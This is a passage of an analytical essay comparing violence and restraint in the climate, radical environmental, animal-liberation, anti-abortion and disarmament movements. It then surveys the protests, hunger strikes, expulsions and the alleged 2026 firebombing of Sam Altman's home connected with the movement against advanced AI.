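The Plowshares activists believed that killing was always wrong, and they opposed weapons that they could not have eliminated by killing anyone. Either fact could explain why they hurt nobody. Finding out which mattered more requires a comparison with movements whose members also thought that mass death or an irreparable loss was under way, but who had different beliefs about killing or different targets. The climate movement, radical environmentalists, animal liberationists and American opponents of abortion all fit this description.

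If moral conviction matters most, we would expect a movement that forbids harming people to kill rarely, even when its members are desperate and know where their opponents live. We would expect some killing from a movement that allows force in defence of the innocent. If training and organisation matter most, we would expect mass campaigns with rules and stewards to be more peaceful than secret cells.

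If the strategic explanation is right, violence should grow when courts and parliaments seem closed to a movement, and it should target people whose deaths would appear to achieve something. The sceptical view is that killers are so rare in any movement that their number depends mostly on luck and on how many committed members the movement has.

### The climate movement

Climate activists have had plenty of reason to despair of politics. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Don't More Climate Activists Turn to Sabotage?* (2025) points out that governments have failed to deal with climate change in the thirty-odd years since they signed a treaty promising to do so. Senior politicians, including Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, have called it an "existential threat". In 2007 the writer John Lanchester found it strange that climate activists had committed no terrorism, and the essay finds the near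 absence of violence even stranger eighteen years later.

The essay gives examples of attacks but no total. In one of the most destructive, two Americans, Ruby Montoya and Jessica Reznicek, set fire to six machines building the Dakota Access oil pipeline in Iowa in 2016. The German group Ende Gelände has occupied coal mines since 2014 and admitted damaging equipment at a gas terminal in 2022. People have been injured at some protests. At a mine near Aachen in 2019, police beat five protesters so badly that they needed hospital treatment, and four officers were hurt. In France, members of Soulèvements de la Terre fired home-made firework mortars at police during a campaign against a reservoir. The essay reports no killing by a climate activist.

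Its main explanation is the lack of a good target. In the winter of 1936–37, strikers at General Motors could stop the whole company by occupying the few factories that made car bodies. Fossil fuels have no such bottleneck, because people burn them everywhere, and sabotage large enough to matter would raise energy prices and turn the public against the saboteurs. The same reasoning applies to murder. An activist can easily find out who runs an oil company, but if the activist killed that person, the company would appoint someone else and its customers would go on buying petrol. So besides knowing who an enemy is and where to find them, an attacker must think that killing them would prevent harm.

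A lack of political and legal routes to change explains less of why movements turn to killing. Climate activists in rich democracies can vote, sue and sometimes win. In 2007 six people tried to shut down a British coal power station at Kingsnorth, and a jury acquitted them because it accepted that they were preventing greater damage. But emissions have kept rising, and courts have become harsher. A British judge sent five members of Just Stop Oil to prison for four years or more for their part in blocking a motorway. If defeat and repression led to killing, we would expect climate activists to have killed people by now. Carnegie thinks sabotage may become more popular, and it is too early to rule that out.

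Moral conviction also fits as an explanation. Most large climate groups ask their members not to hurt anyone, though many of them defend the rule on practical grounds. The essay deliberately leaves out "ecofascist" violence, but it is relevant here. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 called himself an eco-fascist and blamed immigration for environmental damage. Race was his main concern, and he had nothing to do with the climate movement. But his case shows that concern for the planet does not restrain someone whose other beliefs permit murder.

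### Arson with a rule against killing

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) and the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) went much further than most climate activists. Both began in Britain, the ALF in 1976 and the ELF in 1992, and neither had leaders or a membership list. A person joined by carrying out an attack and claiming it in the group's name. The ELF's press office described the stakes in terms a disarmament campaigner might have recognised. In a statement reprinted in The Anarchist Library's *A Historical Scholarly Collection of Writings on the Earth Liberation Front*, it said that the earth, "and therefore all of us born to it, are under attack". The ELF became famous in October 1998, when it burned buildings at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado.

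*An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013) counted 239 arsons and bombings by the two groups in the United States between 1995 and 2010. Most of the bombs were designed to start fires. Private homes were the most common target, at 23 per cent, followed by meat and food plants, car dealerships and universities. Urban sprawl was the main motive for about the same share of attacks, so many of the homes were probably new or unfinished. Two-thirds of the attacks took place in the West, and one cell, known as the Family, carried out more than 20.

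*Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (Carson, LaFree and Dugan, 2012), a wider count, found 1,069 crimes between 1970 and 2007 and classed 17 per cent of them as terrorism. The attackers overwhelmingly aimed to damage property. *Eco-Violence* (2002), from the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks American extremists, described thousands of violent crimes by the two movements' militants but no killings in the United States.

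The guidelines of both groups told members to take every precaution against harming any animal, human or not, but nobody trained them to follow it. Carson and colleagues note that groups without a hierarchy have little opportunity to restrain their most extreme cells, and Chermak and colleagues found that very few of the convicted attackers had previously been active in legal protest. If the organisational explanation were right, such people should have been among the most likely to kill.

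The attackers had also lost faith in legal channels. Chermak and colleagues' definition of an extremist includes the belief that the political system cannot or will not prevent the destruction of the environment or of whole species. Because they chose their cases by that definition, their study cannot show how many other environmentalists agreed. Despair of politics may explain why these attackers burned buildings, but it did not lead them to kill.

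Animal liberation is a harder test of moral conviction because its activists had clearer targets. Scientists, fur farmers and slaughterhouse workers kill animals themselves, and some activists consider these daily killings comparable to killing people. Activists also knew where these people lived. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a campaign against the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences, sent death threats to people connected with the company and its business partners. One of the company's main financial backers sold its shares after a series of protests, so intimidation seemed to work.

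Some British activists used violence against people. A group called the Justice Department sent letter bombs, and in 2001 attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, outside his home. But Busher and colleagues found that attacks on people stayed very rare, even when the police made milder methods difficult. Senior ALF activists condemned the letter bombs. When someone set fire to a pub and endangered bystanders, the ALF's supporters' group refused the defendants the money it usually gave to activists awaiting trial, and nobody carried out a similar attack afterwards. This refusal is one of the internal brakes those researchers describe, and it did not require training or a central command.

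Some people on the edges of these movements did kill. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three Americans with bombs between 1985 and 1995 because he wanted to destroy industrial society, but he belonged to no group. In 2002 Volkert van der Graaf, a Dutch environmental and animal-rights campaigner, shot the politician Pim Fortuyn, though he told the court he did it to protect Muslims and other vulnerable people. In Maryland, James Lee, whom some news outlets called an environmental militant, took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters. Police shot him dead, as they had Norman Mayer at the Washington Monument. Figures limited to the ELF and ALF leave these men out, which makes environmental radicalism look somewhat safer than it was.

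### Killings by opponents of abortion

American opponents of abortion believe that it kills a human being, and large numbers of abortions have taken place since the Supreme Court legalised it nationally in 1973. Most opponents have protested peacefully. The National Abortion Federation, an association of abortion providers, has collected reports from clinics since 1977. Its *NAF 2024 Violence & Disruption Report* lists 1,071 blockades, at which police made 33,914 arrests. Many of the blockaders sat in front of clinic doors and let the police carry them away, much as people did at Livermore. The report also lists 203 arsons, 42 bombings, 26 attempted murders and 11 murders.

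The National Abortion Federation campaigns for access to abortion, and its figures for threats depend on which clinics send reports. Its murder count is more reliable, because the police and courts investigated each death. Its arson count is too high by a few, since its case notes include a fire in New Jersey for which a man admitted insurance fraud and one in California that a burglar set to hide his crime.

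Opponents of abortion carried out about 245 arsons and bombings, and the environmentalists of the ELF and ALF about 239, though the periods and definitions differ. If burning buildings usually led to murder, both movements should have produced killers, but only the anti-abortion movement did. Fire and explosives caused one of the 11 deaths, and gunmen caused the rest.

The first murder came in March 1993, when Michael Griffin shot Dr David Gunn outside a clinic in Pensacola, Florida. Busher and colleagues cite a scholar who called this a "decisive break" with the movement's nonviolent methods and said it "opened the floodgates". Five months later Rachelle Shannon shot and wounded another doctor, George Tiller, in Kansas. She had burned several clinics the year before, and her move from arson to shooting is a clear example of the escalation that Clamshell's moderates feared. Paul Hill killed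 a doctor and his escort in Pensacola in 1994, and John Salvi shot and killed two women at clinics near Boston that December. In 1998 a bomb in Alabama killed a police officer, and James Kopp shot Dr Barnett Slepian in his home. Scott Roeder murdered Tiller in his church in 2009, and Robert Dear killed three people at a Planned Parenthood clinic in Colorado Springs in 2015.

Unlike opponents of nuclear weapons, these attackers could name people who, as they saw it, were doing the killing with their own hands. A doctor was not guarded like a general, and one man with a rifle could reach him at home, at work or at church. His death also seemed to save lives at once, because he would perform no operations the next day. Dear, whom courts found unfit to stand trial, claimed to have killed three people but "saved probably 3,000 babies", according to Abortion, Every Day's *20 Year Old Man Planned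 to Murder Montana Abortion Provider*. After Tiller's murder, his family closed his clinic. Killing an official during the Cold War might have started the war it was meant to prevent, but nobody thought that shooting a doctor would cause more abortions.

The murderers did not always choose such targets, though. Only five of the 11 victims died in attacks aimed at a particular doctor, and one of those five was the escort. Salvi shot two clinic workers, and the bomb in Alabama killed a police officer. Its maker, Eric Rudolph, had also bombed a gay bar and the Atlanta Olympics. Having a named doctor to target explains the murders by Griffin, Hill, Kopp and Roeder much better than those by the other three killers.

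The killers also had a justification that other movements lacked. Before the 1994 murders in Pensacola, Hill had circulated a statement, signed by a few dozen people, that any force a person may use to defend a born child may also be used to defend an unborn one. The reasoning is that killing the innocent is so wrong that someone may kill to prevent it, which most people accept about a gunman in a school. The main anti-abortion organisations rejected Hill's conclusion and condemned the murders, but they shared his premise, so they could not refute him by saying that a foetus is less than a child. They had to argue that private citizens have no right to execute people, or that murder damages the cause.

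The closing of legal channels may have contributed to the killings. In 1992 the Supreme Court confirmed that states could not ban abortion, and Griffin shot Gunn seven weeks after Bill Clinton, who supported abortion rights, became president. All seven fatal attacks took place under Democratic presidents, although Democrats held the office for only half of the years between 1977 and 2024. But with so few cases, such a pattern is easy to find after the fact. No fatal attacks took place under Jimmy Carter or Joe Biden, and clinics burned regularly under Ronald Reagan, who opposed abortion.

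Congress responded to Gunn's murder with the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act of 1994, which made it a federal crime to threaten clinic staff or block a clinic. In Mother Jones' *Inside the latest, and scariest, iteration of America's endless abortion wars* (2026), the historian Mary Ziegler describes a "big, foundational shift" and credits the law with reducing violence. The federation says that violence fell by 30 per cent. But ten of the 11 murders happened after the law took effect, so it did not stop determined killers, whatever its effect on blockades. By penalizing peaceful blockades, it may have left the most militant people with fewer alternatives to violence, though Griffin and Shannon had acted before it passed.

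The sceptic can point to how few people were involved. Seven men committed all 11 anti-abortion murders, in a country of more than 250 million. Relative to population, that is fewer killers than the Red Army Faction had in West Germany. A movement's reputation for violence can therefore depend on a handful of people. If seven of the millions who feared nuclear war had killed, as Griffin and Roeder did, the disarmament movement might now have a similar reputation.

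One killing may also inspire others for a long time, and the disarmament movement never had a first murder for anyone to copy. In March 2026 prosecutors in Montana charged Charles Felix Jones, aged 20, after he went to an abortion doctor's home with a gun. KTVH's *Court documents* reports that he told police the attacks of the 1990s had inspired him, and that he had planned to shoot the doctor but changed his mind as he approached the house. He has pleaded not guilty.

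### Which explanation survives

| Movement | Rule about harming people | Usual target | Legal channels | Killings | Explanations that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Most groups forbid it | Fuel infrastructure, replaceable and widespread | Open, with poor results | None reported by Carnegie | Lack of useful targets; conviction |
| Earth Liberation Front | Guidelines forbid it | Buildings and vehicles | Open, but members had given up on them | None known | Conviction; lack of useful targets |
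| Animal liberation | Guidelines forbid it | Laboratories, farms and their staff | Open, with slow results | None known in the ALF's name | Conviction |
| Anti-abortion | Most groups forbid it, but a minority defended killing | Clinics and named doctors | Unable to ban abortion until 2022 | 11 | Useful targets; a creed that allowed defensive killing; closed channels |
| Disarmament | Pacifist rule, widely adopted | Weapons and replaceable officials | Partly open | None by the mainstream movement | Conviction; lack of useful targets |

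The organisational explanation is weakest at accounting for killing. The ELF killed no one despite having no training, while some members of the anti-abortion movement committed murder even though the movement organised disciplined mass blockades. Training can keep a blockade peaceful, but the killings of doctors happened away from blockades.

Creed and targets are harder to separate, because in most of these movements both would predict the same behavior, but two cases help. Animal liberationists had potential victims within reach and a rule against harming them, and they rarely hurt anyone. The Red Army Faction's creed permitted murder, and it killed Siemens's head of research even though his death could not bring down capitalism. Both cases suggest that what people believed about killing mattered more than whether a killing would have worked. The animal-liberation case is weaker than it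 looks, however, because killing a scientist would have achieved less than killing an abortion doctor. A laboratory can replace a scientist more easily than a small town could replace its only abortion doctor.

Studies of armed groups also suggest that creed matters. Asal and Rethemeyer (2008), in *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak*, found that only 39 per cent of the 395 terrorist organisations active between 1998 and 2005 had killed anyone. Environmentalist, leftist and anarchist groups were far less likely to kill than religious ones, though larger groups and those with more allies were more likely to kill, whatever their beliefs. Levy (2021), in *Lethal Beliefs*, found that jihadist groups were deadlier than others, especially those that expected the end of the world. Neither study shows that religion or apocalyptic belief in general leads to murder. The Plowshares activists were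 religious and feared a man-made apocalypse, but they believed they had a religious duty to love their enemies. Both studies also start with organisations already classed as terrorist, so they can't explain why most movements never form one.

Explaining killing by a movement's creed risks circular reasoning, because once a movement has killed, it is easy to find a text that excuses killing and call that its creed. Most anti-abortion activists believed that murder was wrong, and Kaczynski and van der Graaf show that a few people will kill whatever the people around them think. A fairer claim is that killing becomes more likely when people in a movement can find a respectable argument for it and some companions who accept it. Hill had both, but someone at a CND meeting in 1983 who proposed shooting a warhead designer would probably have found neither, though nobody has tested this.

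Five movements are too few to settle the matter, and they are not a random sample. People remember movements that were unusually violent or unusually restrained, and leaving out the suffragettes, the anti-apartheid struggle or the American civil rights movement changes the balance. The explanations also overlap, since a rule against violence can come from conviction, fear of losing support, or both.

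Better data could separate the effects of creed and circumstances. Researchers would first need a list of attacks for each movement that uses the same definitions, along with an estimate of how many people were committed enough to break the law. *Historical spatio-temporal data on North American radical environmental direct-action events* (Almquist, Bagozzi and Blinova, 2025) provides such a list for radical environmentalists and animal liberationists, but nothing equally systematic covers the disarmament movement. Researchers would also need to know about attacks that people considered and gave up. Jones's statement to the police is valuable because people who abandon a murder seldom explain why. Old police files and interviews with former activists might show whether anyone in the disarmament movement got as far as he did, and whether conscience, friends or doubts about the result stopped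 them.

A change in American policy may provide another test of whether blockades give militants an alternative to violence or prepare them for it. In January 2025 Donald Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the FACE Act, and the Justice Department said it would enforce the law only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving death or serious injury. Blockades became less risky, while murder remained as serious a crime as before. Killings should therefore become rarer if blockades are an alternative to violence, and more common if they prepare people for it. The *NAF 2025 Violence & Disruption Report*, from the National Abortion Federation, already shows blockades rising from one to six in a year, and death threats and threats of harm from 38 to 81. But opponents of abortion carried out a fatal attack only about once every three years between 1993 and 2015, so a change in the murder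 rate could take decades to become clear.

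## What AI activists have done so far

The movement against advanced AI is much younger than the movements against abortion or animal testing, so its record is short. Its supporters object to lost jobs, surveillance and the electricity that data centres use, among other things. The activists most like the disarmament campaigners fear that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race have organised much of their protest.

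By early December 2026 members of these groups had marched, lobbied, blocked doors and gone on hunger strike, all of which are low on the ladder of protest. Nobody had died in an attack connected with the groups. But a co-founder of Stop AI had disappeared after an alleged assault on a colleague, and prosecutors had accused a young man who had posted on two of the groups' forums of trying to kill the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

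### Three groups and their codes

PauseAI has the strictest code of conduct. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in 2023 to press governments to halt work on the most powerful systems. Its members demonstrate and lobby legislators, and anyone can join its public forum on the chat service Discord. It does not allow direct action (Morgan, *Inside the AI resistance*, 2026), so members may not, for example, sit in a company's doorway. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, described its method to CNN as "peaceful, lawful advocacy" (Duffy, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, April 2026).

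PauseAI gives both moral and practical reasons for rejecting violence. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says violence is contrary to the group's aims, "but more to the point" morally wrong. It also says respectful dialogue will prepare the way for a pause.

Stop AI began with Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, who met through PauseAI and wanted to go further than it allowed. Pacifists had drifted away from CND for much the same reason around 1960. Before he took up AI, Reichstadter went on hunger strike for two weeks outside a Florida mayor's office in April 2022 over climate change, and that June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion. He told Morgan that the launch of ChatGPT later that year made an old worry about AI concrete. He came to San Francisco in 2024 after meeting Kirchner,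 and the two agreed on using civil disobedience.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. It told CNN's Duffy that it had always kept to nonviolent activism and that its current leaders were committed to it "in both actions and statements", so members may not advocate violence either. News reports of its protests describe obstruction and arrests but no damage to buildings, so in practice the group has not gone as far up the ladder as the Plowshares activists did.

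Stop the AI Race organises marches aimed at the chief executives of AI companies. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher who is one of its organisers, wants the companies to commit publicly to pausing. He told reporters that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could cause human extinction. Activists call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI, and by late 2026 it had become their main target.

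### Marches and blockades

Stop AI protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco office in February 2025. The organisers announced beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors. The group demanded that OpenAI close and that the government permanently ban artificial general intelligence, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. One protester argued that nobody should build a system smarter than humans without proof that it would stay safe forever.

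The crowd had a second grievance. Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law, had died in November 2024. The county medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, but his parents disputed that and some protesters suspected murder. Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* reports that protesters locked the building's front doors and chanted that "resistance is justified" when whistleblowers die. The police warned the people at the doors, then arrested them one by one. Some of these protesters believed that the company endangered humanity and might have been involved in Balaji's death, yet they did no more than block its entrance.

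Like the Plowshares defendants, Stop AI's members hoped to argue their cause in court. In November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco public defender's office walked on stage during a public conversation between Altman and the basketball coach Steve Kerr to serve Altman with a subpoena. Stop AI wanted him to testify at the trial of members who had blocked OpenAI's doors, and hoped the jury would hear about the danger of extinction.

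The largest march took place in March 2026. Members of Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly commit to pausing AI development. They then marched to OpenAI and to Elon Musk's company xAI. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports that former technology workers, researchers and members of PauseAI took part. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, though the earlier ones had been small.

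Activists also protested around Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026. On 17 November, members of Stop AI sang outside the company's headquarters. The verse quoted in KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026) warned about the loss of privacy, not extinction. Two larger protests followed on 19 November, the day the shares began trading.

The first was a legal rally against recursive self-improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a well-paid job at OpenAI over his fears about AI, asked the crowd to picture a swarm of AI systems running experiments, sharing results and building their successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, called for a complete ban and said that "the companies are the problem". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that Anthropic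 had told investors that letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised would not be safe. The disarmament movement had also drawn on insiders, starting with physicists who had worked on the bomb.

At noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the entrance. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that police arrested protesters at the building owner's request, took them to a station and cited them. Speaking through a megaphone, Reichstadter called the blockade "the first step in mobilizing the mass collective action" needed to end AI development.

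A separate group protested that day outside the Nasdaq building in New York. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which relays a report in The Guardian, says the participants were concerned about the environment, national security, surveillance cameras and immigration officers' use of AI. They opposed the same company, but their conduct is weak evidence of how people who fear extinction behave.

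| Protest | Turnout | Arrests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI at OpenAI, February 2025 | About 35 | 3 | Golden Gate Xpress; KTVU |
| Stop the AI Race at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, March 2026 | Nearly 200 | None mentioned | Futurism |
| Rally and Stop AI blockade at Anthropic, 19 November 2026 | More than 100 | 4 | IBTimes UK; KTVU |
| Protest outside Nasdaq, New York, 19 November 2026 | About 30 | Several people detained | UA.News |

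The figure for the third protest is uncertain. The Guardian's reporter saw only about three dozen people outside Anthropic at 11:00, an hour before the blockade, and the higher figure may cover the whole day. Either way, the crowd was far smaller than those at the disarmament rallies. Wittner's count for New York in June 1982 is about 2,500 times the size of all four crowds combined.

### Hunger strikes

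Some activists have risked their health by going on hunger strike. A hunger strike is usually legal and harms only the striker, so it belongs near the bottom of the ladder, though the striker may suffer more than someone who spends a night in a cell.

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He asked the company's managers and staff to stop racing towards general intelligence and to repair the harm they had done. Trazzi began his own strike days later outside Google DeepMind's London office. Neither company responded. Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, writing that people with "everything at stake" could not stand by while corrupt governments protected the companies. The strikes led to no change of policy, but Morgan reports that outlets including Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered them.

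Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that he started posting daily updates on 23 November and that several people joined him for a "non-meal" on Thanksgiving. He wanted Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement, stop developing AI altogether, and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

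Callender listed eight conditions and promised to end his hunger strike if Anthropic met any one of them, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One condition was a warning to users that "AI might kill everyone". He also asked Californians to phone their governor and request a legislative session on recursive self-improvement.

Callender told Tom's Hardware that it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if his hunger strike had to last more than 40 days, and that he planned to protest against OpenAI next (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). A second person had joined him by then. This approach is more calculating than that of the Plowshares activists, many of whom tried not to depend on results. It is also more dangerous for the striker, because the pressure on the company grows as his health gets worse.

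The strike reached its tenth day on 2 December. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. A similar gap existed among people who feared nuclear war.

### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Kirchner had been one of Stop AI's most visible members. He spoke to reporters at the February 2025 protest and did much to make the group willing to break the law. The group expelled him in November 2025.

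Stop AI said in a public statement that Kirchner had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. It said he had also renounced nonviolence, and that the member feared he might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. According to the group, the others kept him away from the money, told the police about their fears and expelled him. The group said he met them later the same day, accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done.

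They were still in touch with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November, and did not think then that he was an immediate threat or had a weapon. The next morning they found his home in Oakland unlocked and empty. They warned the security departments of the major American companies trying to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities), then published the statement to reach anyone else who might be in danger. They said they knew of no specific threat. OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices that Friday because of a reported threat.

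The statement ended with a message to Kirchner that his friends cared about him and that, as far as they knew, "you haven't yet crossed a line you can't come back from".

This account of the quarrel comes from the people who had just expelled him, and an accusation of assault is not a conviction. But the group had little reason to invent it, since telling the police and the public that its co-founder might be dangerous damaged its reputation and gave its opponents an argument. If the assault happened as described, it is violence by the definition used here, though it arose from a dispute over money and the victim was a fellow activist. The feared attack on AI employees does not count, since Stop AI reported no attempt.

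Kirchner's colleagues publicly denounced violence on their own side at once, which the anti-nuclear committees at Lemóniz had not done. They acted partly because of what he had said, before anyone outside the group had been hurt. But they could not keep track of him afterwards, and expelling him may have cut him off from the people best able to calm him down.

In April 2026 Stop AI said that it had removed its co-founders after they made "provocative statements regarding violence" the year before. Duffy's report does not name them. Reichstadter spoke at the group's blockade in November 2026 and introduced himself as a co-founder, so either the statement did not refer to him or he and the group had since reconciled.

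### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The more serious case began on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, walked up to Altman's house in San Francisco at about 3:30 a.m. and threw a lit Molotov cocktail. It set fire to the top of the driveway gate. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt, and the authorities did not say whether Altman had been at home.

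Moreno-Gama worked part-time at a pizzeria and had attended a community college. His lawyers say he had no criminal record. Prosecutors allege that he spent weeks preparing and brought a gun, ammunition, a knife and kerosene from Texas or collected them on the way. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, relays a San Francisco Chronicle report that a hotel housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him two days after the attack. Police were also looking for a young woman who had phoned the hotel to ask for a late checkout for him. That call is weak evidence of a plot, since a friend or relative could have made it without knowing his plans.

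The best evidence of motive is a document that police say he was carrying. The U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says the document was titled "Your Last Warning" and named Moreno-Gama as its author. According to the release, he argued in it for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, admitted trying to kill Altman, and asked others to join him. He closed with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Investigators say he emailed a version to his former college the same day.

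Extinction was a central theme of his writing. According to court papers quoted in SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), the document referred to humanity's "impending extinction". eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes earlier posts calling AI development "a race to the grave" and predicting "the end of human intellectual dominance". If the document is his and prosecutors are right about what he did, he tried to kill someone because he thought AI would destroy humanity. The nearest equivalent in the disarmament movement is Norman Mayer, who threatened to blow up the Washington Monument but had no explosives in his van.

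California has brought eight charges against Moreno-Gama, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard at the house, attempted arson, and possession of an incendiary device. Associated Press' *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* gives the possible sentence for these charges as 19 years to life. The federal government has charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The United States Attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

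He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had publicly supported peaceful ways of dealing with the danger of AI and had acted in a mental health crisis, without wanting to hurt anyone. She called the case "a property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of turning vandalism into attempted murder to win a billionaire's favour, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that she would have brought the same case if the victim had been any other San Francisco resident.

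The two sides argued over this at a bail hearing in May. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that Ward described Moreno-Gama as a normal young man who began seeing a psychiatrist in February, with symptoms that included psychosis. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report it handed over. She said it was "frankly luck" that nobody had been killed, and that his family and community support in Texas had not stopped him. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but kept him in jail as a danger to the public. He said that throwing a firebomb at a house was extraordinary, "no matter how incompetently" it was done.

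Whether the attack counts as violence in the sense used here or as property damage depends largely on whether he meant to hurt anyone. Prosecutors cite the document and the threats at OpenAI, while the defence cites the damage to the gate and his state of mind. He could have been both ill and afraid of extinction, since a psychotic person can take up a fear that many sane people share and draw a conclusion from it that they would reject.

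The most recent reported hearing was on 8 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that would let him apply for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. His lawyers had been expected to seek it, but Ward said they were not doing so for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. None of the charges had been proved.

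### What the groups knew about him

Moreno-Gama had been in contact with PauseAI and Stop AI, but only online. PauseAI (2026) reported after the attack that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group said that none explicitly called for violence, but that its moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the organisation.

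In a post dated 3 December 2025 and quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Disarmament campaigners used the same image of a clock near midnight, and most readers would take the sentence as a call to join a march. If moderators expelled everyone who wrote like that, they would lose many peaceful members.

This account comes from PauseAI, which had an obvious interest in playing down the connection. The Decoder (2026) reports that after the attack a moderator began deleting Moreno-Gama's messages as part of the group's usual procedure for banning someone, a mistake that could have looked like concealment. SFist describes his posts as two years old, but Duffy reports that PauseAI confirmed he had posted in the weeks before the attack. SFist probably confused the date he joined with the dates of his messages, since the December post was four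 months old when he was arrested.

He was more direct on Stop AI's forum. Early in 2026, the group says, he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" When the answer was yes, he stopped posting. Mills (2026), in *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman*, recalls finding him on a Stop AI server and interviewing him in January. His username was "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. In an exchange with the hosts of the podcast *The Last Invention*, he spoke of "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", alluding to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

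Both groups enforced their rules, and neither had trained him, met him at a protest or given him a task. A moderator can stop people from discussing violence on a server, but someone who leaves may keep thinking about it where nobody will argue with him.

### Other attacks and the public reaction

Two shootings in 2026 are easy to confuse with the firebombing. Someone later fired a gun near Altman's house, but fear of human extinction has not been established as the motive. Three days before the firebombing, someone reportedly fired into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis whose district had just had a data centre approved, and left a note at his door reading "no data centers". The note suggests a local dispute over a building, much like the disputes over reactors that critics sometimes held against the disarmament movement. People have also vandalised self-driving taxis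 and delivery robots, but those attacks are not evidence of what the vandals thought about extinction.

Duffy found users of X who called the attack on Altman justified, and one who described Moreno-Gama and Mangione as heroes. The comments were anonymous, and nobody knows how many of the people who wrote them feared extinction, hated billionaires or wanted attention.

The sociologist Doug McAdam told CNN that it is not unusual for a movement like this one to produce a radical flank, and that radical outbursts have sometimes made moderates look more credible. He thought the movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people condemned its fringe. The experience at Lemóniz suggests the opposite, and PauseAI's leaders clearly feared the attack on Altman's house would damage their movement. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, was flying to Washington to prepare a peaceful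 demonstration and meet members of Congress when news of the attack broke. When she landed, reporters asked her about the attacker.

OpenAI's Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified and good-faith criticism was welcome, but asked everyone to calm their rhetoric and tactics. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human values, objected to treating every critic as a "doomer", then softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks.

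## Which of the restraining features AI activism shares

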